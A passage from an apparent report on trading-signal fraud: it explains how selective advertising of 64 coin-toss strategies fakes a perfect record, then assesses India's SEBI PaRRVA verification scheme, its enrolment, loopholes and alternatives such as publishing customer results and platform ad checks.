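Suppose a seller creates 64 strategies, each of which predicts whether the share index will rise or fall in each of the next six months. He makes every prediction by tossing a coin, and publishes the hashes of all 384 predictions before the first month begins. Each strategy has a 1 in 64 chance of being right all six times, so on average one will have a perfect record, though there is a 36 percent chance that none will.

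He can remove even that risk. A series of six rises or falls has exactly 64 possible versions, so he can give each strategy a different one. One of them must then be right every month:

| Months predicted correctly | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of strategies | 1 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 1 |

A buyer who saw the whole table would see that the average was three out of six, the same as guessing. But the seller advertises only the perfect strategy, with a genuine timestamp on every prediction. The seller is selecting results as in the mailing scheme described earlier, except that the buyer now has what looks like cryptographic proof of skill.

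| Duty on the seller | Does it defeat the scheme? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fix every prediction in advance | No | He did |
| Have an auditor check the advertised record | No | The record is accurate |
| Show returns after fees | No | A fee doesn't change the number of correct predictions |
| Add a disclaimer | No | The same disclaimer would appear beside a skilled forecaster's record |
| Register every strategy | Not by itself | Buyers see only the advertisement |
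| Show all current strategies in the advertisement | Not by itself | He can close the other 63 first |
| Keep failed strategies in the register | Not by itself | Buyers may never look at the register |
| All of the last three | Yes | The advertisement has to give the results of all 64 |

Even together, the three duties work only if the register identifies the people behind each seller. Otherwise one person could set up 64 companies with one strategy each, and the winning company could truthfully say that it had never run another strategy. A registration fee of $1,000 per company might not deter him, because 54 subscribers paying $99 a month would cover the $64,000 total in a year.

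Requiring a longer record wouldn't help much either, because software can generate the 4,096 strategies needed for twelve correct months as easily as 64.

### How India's verification agency works

India has gone furthest in turning these duties into law. SEBI previously prohibited registered advisers and research analysts from mentioning past performance in advertisements. Brokers that offered algorithmic trading couldn't refer to an algorithm's past or expected returns, or associate with a platform that did. In April 2025, SEBI's *Recognition and operationalization of Past Risk and Return Verification Agency (PaRRVA)* (2025) allowed these firms to advertise their performance, but only with figures that a PaRRVA has verified.

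The agency has to be an established credit rating agency, which works with a stock exchange that acts as its data centre. SEBI chose CARE Ratings and the National Stock Exchange. Under the 2025 framework, the process is:

1. An adviser or analyst sends recommendations to the data centre, either when clients receive them or at the end of the day, depending on the type of recommendation.
2. Exchanges, clearing corporations and depositories supply their own data, and the mutual fund association supplies fund prices.
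3. The data centre calculates risk and return using the agency's method.
4. The agency publishes the results on its website, where investors can see them.

The agency must keep the verified results for at least five years, and the data centre must also keep the underlying data. CARE remains responsible for the work even though the exchange does the calculations.

The scheme needs analysts to submit day trades to the data centre immediately. If an analyst sends clients a day trade at 10 a.m. and it has lost money by 2 p.m., he could leave it out of an end-of-day upload. Clients would still have the message on their phones, but somebody would have to compare it with the register to notice the omission. A delay of a few hours makes little difference when an analyst recommends holding a share for six months.

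For an adviser or analyst, the verified figure is the return a client would have earned by following the recommendations. The record is live because the seller submits signals as he issues them, but the performance is hypothetical because it needn't match any real account. SEBI requires a disclaimer that clients' actual returns may differ because of the prices they get. SEBI left the calculation method to the agency, so a buyer should check whether a figure is net of the subscription fee, which can exceed the gains on a small account.

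CARE earns fees from the firms whose claims it checks, as credit rating agencies do from the companies whose bonds they rate, and it could lose customers if it used a stricter method. An oversight committee is supposed to limit this conflict by commissioning an audit every six months and monitoring the fees. CARE and the exchange reported difficulty forming the committee, so SEBI's *Operationalisation of Past Risk and Return Verification Agency (“PaRRVA”)* (2026) changed who could sit on it. Independent members must now outnumber the representatives of CARE and the exchange. But SEBI counts representatives of the advisers, analysts and brokers as independent, even though these firms also benefit from flattering figures.

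### What the Indian rules catch

SEBI bars sellers from presenting their results selectively. An advertisement that cites one verified portfolio or algorithm must also state how many of the seller's portfolios or algorithms the agency verified in that period, and the range of their results. A claim about individual share or day-trading tips must cover all such tips and may not name a particular share. The seller can't choose convenient dates, and every claim must link to a full summary on the agency's website.

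The seller with 64 strategies would therefore have to advertise his perfect record as one of 64, alongside a strategy that was wrong every month, which would probably put off anyone who read it. The rules don't explicitly cover an owner who spreads his strategies over several registered firms, although SEBI could still treat this as misleading buyers.

SEBI's *Ease of doing business* (2025) confirms that the agency verifies only the period after a provider joins, so backtests get no credit. A provider could try a thousand algorithms on past prices and submit the best one, but its verified record would still begin only when it joined. This is the scheme's greatest advantage over the American rules, which control how advisers present backtests but still allow some buyers to see them.

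Advisers and analysts must also send their recommendations through the platform for a 90-day "cooling-off" period before they can use their verified results, according to Business Standard's *Sebi nudges brokerage firms to join return verification platform* (2026). This prevents a seller from joining and immediately advertising one good week. But 90 days is far too short to identify skill. Over a quarter, a worthless strategy has about a one-in-six chance of showing an annualized Sharpe ratio above 2. Official verification also establishes only what the signals returned, but buyers may take it as a sign that the signals work.

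Rankings could make this problem worse. On October 8, 2026, SEBI adopted a common advertising code that lets regulated firms advertise ratings or rankings from a PaRRVA, according to Business Standard's *Sebi notifies common ad code, allows celebrity endorsements for brands* (2026). Firms must explain the ranking in the advertisement or tell readers where to find an explanation, and must state that the ranking is only one factor to consider. The ranking must cover all relevant firms in its category.

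The last condition prevents a seller from commissioning a contest against a few weak rivals, but it doesn't remove luck. If the agency ranked 360 unrelated services with no skill after 90 days, the winner should have a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 5.9, using the formula given earlier. A ranking would let the luckiest seller advertise that result, even though the code bars him from showing only his luckiest strategy. CARE's ranking method will therefore matter more than the conditions in the code. A good method would require several years of results, adjust for the number of firms and perhaps treat firms as tied when their records are too similar.

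### Old records until 2028

Advisers and analysts complained that they would have to start with no record. In October 2025, SEBI responded with a temporary exception that lets them show a client results from before the agency opened, provided that an accountant has certified the figures. They may share these results only one to one and at the client's request, so the figures can't appear on a website or social media. A disclaimer must state that PaRRVA hasn't verified the results.

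An accountant can confirm that 30 recommendations earned an average of 8 percent, but would find it much harder to establish that there weren't 30 others that lost money, because nobody was collecting the recommendations at the time. The exception therefore leaves part of the old problem unsolved, although the ban on publishing the figures should limit the harm. The exception ends on May 3, 2028, two years after the agency's regular service began. From then on, advisers and analysts may show clients only verified figures.

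To use the exception, they had to enrol with the agency by August 3, 2026. That day, SEBI extended the deadline to September 3 after requests from the industry and the agency, according to SEBI's *Extension of timeline for enrolment with PaRRVA* (2026). So some firms may have enrolled mainly to keep using their unverified figures for two more years.

### Who had joined by October 2026

CARE and the exchange started a trial of the service on December 8, 2025. SEBI had planned for two months, with the option to extend, and kept the results private during the trial. Regular service began on May 4, 2026, according to a press release from SEBI (2026). Business Standard reported that commercial reporting followed in September, and gave these figures for October:

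| | Registered with SEBI | Enrolled with PaRRVA | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research analysts | About 2,270 | Over 250 | 11% |
| Investment advisers | 1,048 | About 110 | 10% |
| Total | About 3,300 | About 360 | 11% |

The enrolment totals come from unnamed sources. Five months after the scheme's launch, only four of the large brokers that SEBI classes as "qualified stock brokers" had joined: Groww, HDFC Securities, Angel One and SMC Global. No algorithm provider had enrolled, so the scheme's rules for trading bots, the part most relevant to buyers of AI trading products, remained untested.

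The companies involved give a more favourable account. CARE Ratings' *SEBI Chairman Shri Tuhin Kanta Pandey inaugurates PaRRVA pilot launch* (2025) calls the scheme the first of its kind in the world. The company's launch statement, carried in MoneyWorks4Me's *Care Ratings launches PaRRVA with NSE* (2026), said that the platform calculates nearly 50 measures of risk and return, which investors can view by scanning a QR code. Pankaj Prasade, who runs the service at CARE, told Business Standard in October that enrolment had "remained robust" since May and that SEBI had been highly supportive.

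Getting 360 firms to open their records in five months is a respectable start for a voluntary scheme, and many registered firms may never have wanted to advertise their returns. But SEBI was pressing brokers to join, which suggests it wanted more firms to take part. HDFC SKY's *CARE Ratings Launches PaRRVA Platform With NSE; Shares Rise Over 1.7%* (2026), from the trading platform of one of the four brokers, said at the launch that success would depend on how many firms used the service.

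Price is the usual complaint. A large broker that offers advice or research can pay 10 million rupees (roughly $100,000) a year, or pay by usage at 1.25 million rupees for one recommendation of each type, such as single shares, derivatives and day trades. Trading members pay 4 million rupees a year or 500,000 per recommendation, and those with fewer clients pay less. One industry participant told Business Standard that everything about the platform was great except its cost.

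Cost is a good explanation for why a small firm would not enroll, but a poor one for a large broker. With a million clients, the annual fee comes to 10 rupees per client. A broker may have a stronger reason to stay out, because enrolling could force it to publish that its recommendations lost money. If it does not enroll, it gives up only the right to advertise performance.

In theory, pressure from buyers could solve this if they noticed which sellers lacked a verified record. The best sellers would join first, buyers would become suspicious of everyone else, and the next best would join, until only the worst remained outside. But an app with a familiar name and a celebrity in its advertisements may attract as many customers without a verified record. SEBI could instead make enrolment compulsory for any firm that sells recommendations, which would also give the agency a full set of firms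 to rank. The price for individual analysts would then have to be much lower, perhaps with large brokers paying most of the cost.

It is too early to know whether the scheme helps investors. Researchers would need to find out whether customers look at the verified figures, choose different sellers as a result, and lose less money.

### Sellers outside the register

PaRRVA covers only firms that SEBI regulates. Someone who sells AI signals on Telegram without registering can still advertise a win rate of 95 percent. Such advertising is illegal, but selling signals without registration was already illegal before PaRRVA existed.

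SEBI's *Chairman's Statement* for the year to March 2026 reported that 62 percent of investors in SEBI's latest survey were influenced by "finfluencers", people who discuss investments on social media. Many finfluencers had no verified performance data. The figure suggests that a scheme limited to 3,300 registered advisers and analysts misses much of what persuades people to invest, though it doesn't show how many investors bought signals or lost money.

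The scheme gives buyers a simple test. If an Indian seller of share tips advertises returns without a link to a verified record, the buyer should assume the seller is dishonest. A missing verification is much weaker evidence of dishonesty in the United States, where lawful newsletters don't need one. Fraudsters could still copy the QR code and send people to a fake website, just as the "FXflatforex signals" channel copied a German firm's logo. Searching for the seller directly on the agency's website is safer.

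SEBI's other tools for finding unregistered sellers include Project Sudarsan, which monitors social media for unsolicited financial advice, and an AI system that reviews advertisements, according to Pandey. SEBI Check lets investors confirm that a payment will go to a registered firm. It is probably more useful against outright theft than any performance record, because investors can use it just before they pay.

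### Would a ban on performance claims work better?

India's old ban on performance claims in advertisements had some advantages. Regulators could spot a violation by reading the advertisement, and nobody had to pay for verification. Buyers lost little useful information, since most retail products are too new to have a meaningful record.

But the ban also prevented skilled analysts from showing that they were better than lucky ones. Sellers who couldn't mention returns could still impress buyers with fame, a luxurious lifestyle or claims about advanced AI. Unregistered sellers ignored the ban, so the only performance figures investors saw came from people who were already breaking the law. American courts protect truthful advertising, so a complete ban would probably fail there.

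A narrower ban might keep most of the benefits. Regulators could prohibit win rates, since a seller can raise them by moving the profit target and the stop-loss. They could also ban claims based on less than, say, three years of live results. Three years of results wouldn't prove skill, but the rule would prevent sellers from promoting a new product after each lucky quarter. SEBI's new code instead controls the content around the figures. The draft SEBI (2026) published in June barred testimonials and projections, and replaced prior approval for most advertisements with a duty to report them within 24 hours of publication. Reporting after publication is more practical for firms that post dozens of times a day, but it gives a false claim time to spread before anyone reviews it.

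### Publishing what customers earned

A seller's record can be accurate and complete, yet differ greatly from his customers' results, because customers buy late, skip some signals, increase their bets after a win and pay for the subscription. The best measure would include all these effects. European brokers already publish the share of their customers who lose money on contracts for difference, and a signal service or bot provider could do the same.

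India could publish customers' results for trading algorithms more easily than most countries, because each approved algorithm's orders already carry an identifier. An exchange could use it to add up the gains and losses of everyone who used the algorithm. The published figures might include the share of customers who lost money, the median return after all fees, and the total amount gained or lost. The median would show how a typical customer did, and the total would show whether a few large accounts bore most of the losses.

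SEBI currently prohibits claims about the returns of particular clients. This is sensible, because a seller would choose the clients who did best. A compulsory figure for all clients wouldn't have that problem, as long as it included former clients.

A register of customers' results would have other problems. A provider could close a losing product and start again under a new name, so the register would have to keep the failures, as in the case of the 64 strategies. Results also depend on who the customers are, so a bot that attracts cautious people may look better than an identical bot that attracts gamblers. When people follow signals by hand, a broker can't tell which trades came from the seller. Subscribers would have to link their accounts, and those with embarrassing losses might refuse. Requiring customer results is therefore realistic for bots and copy trading, but much less so for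 Telegram channels.

### Duties on advertising platforms and app stores

Many of the schemes described earlier found their victims through advertisements on social media. The companies that sell these advertisements can block them before anybody sees them and, unlike anonymous sellers, can be found and made to pay. Since 2021, Google has required financial advertisers in Britain to show that the financial regulator has authorised them or that they qualify for an exemption. In November 2025, European Union legislators agreed that platforms should compensate payment companies for refunds to fraud victims if the platforms knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. This gives platforms a financial reason to remove fraudulent advertisements, which otherwise earn them money.

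App stores can do similar checks. Pandey reported a partnership with Google Play that puts a "verified" label on the trading apps of registered firms. The label should help people avoid fake copies of a broker's app, but it confirms only that the firm is genuine, not that its signals make money. Fraudsters can also avoid the store by sending victims a link to a website or a file to install. Customers who trust the label may look less critically at what a labelled app recommends.

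A licence check is harder to apply to American signal sellers, because many of them lawfully operate without a licence. If a platform required one, it would shut out honest newsletters, but if it exempted anyone who claimed to be a publisher, any seller could avoid the check by making that claim. The platform could instead check the advertiser's identity and require evidence for any return or win rate in the advertisement. A link to a complete record that included closed strategies would be enough to expose the seller with 64 of them.

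None of this applies to private messages. In the Morocoin case, checking the advertisements could have kept many members out of the WhatsApp groups, but not those invited by friends.
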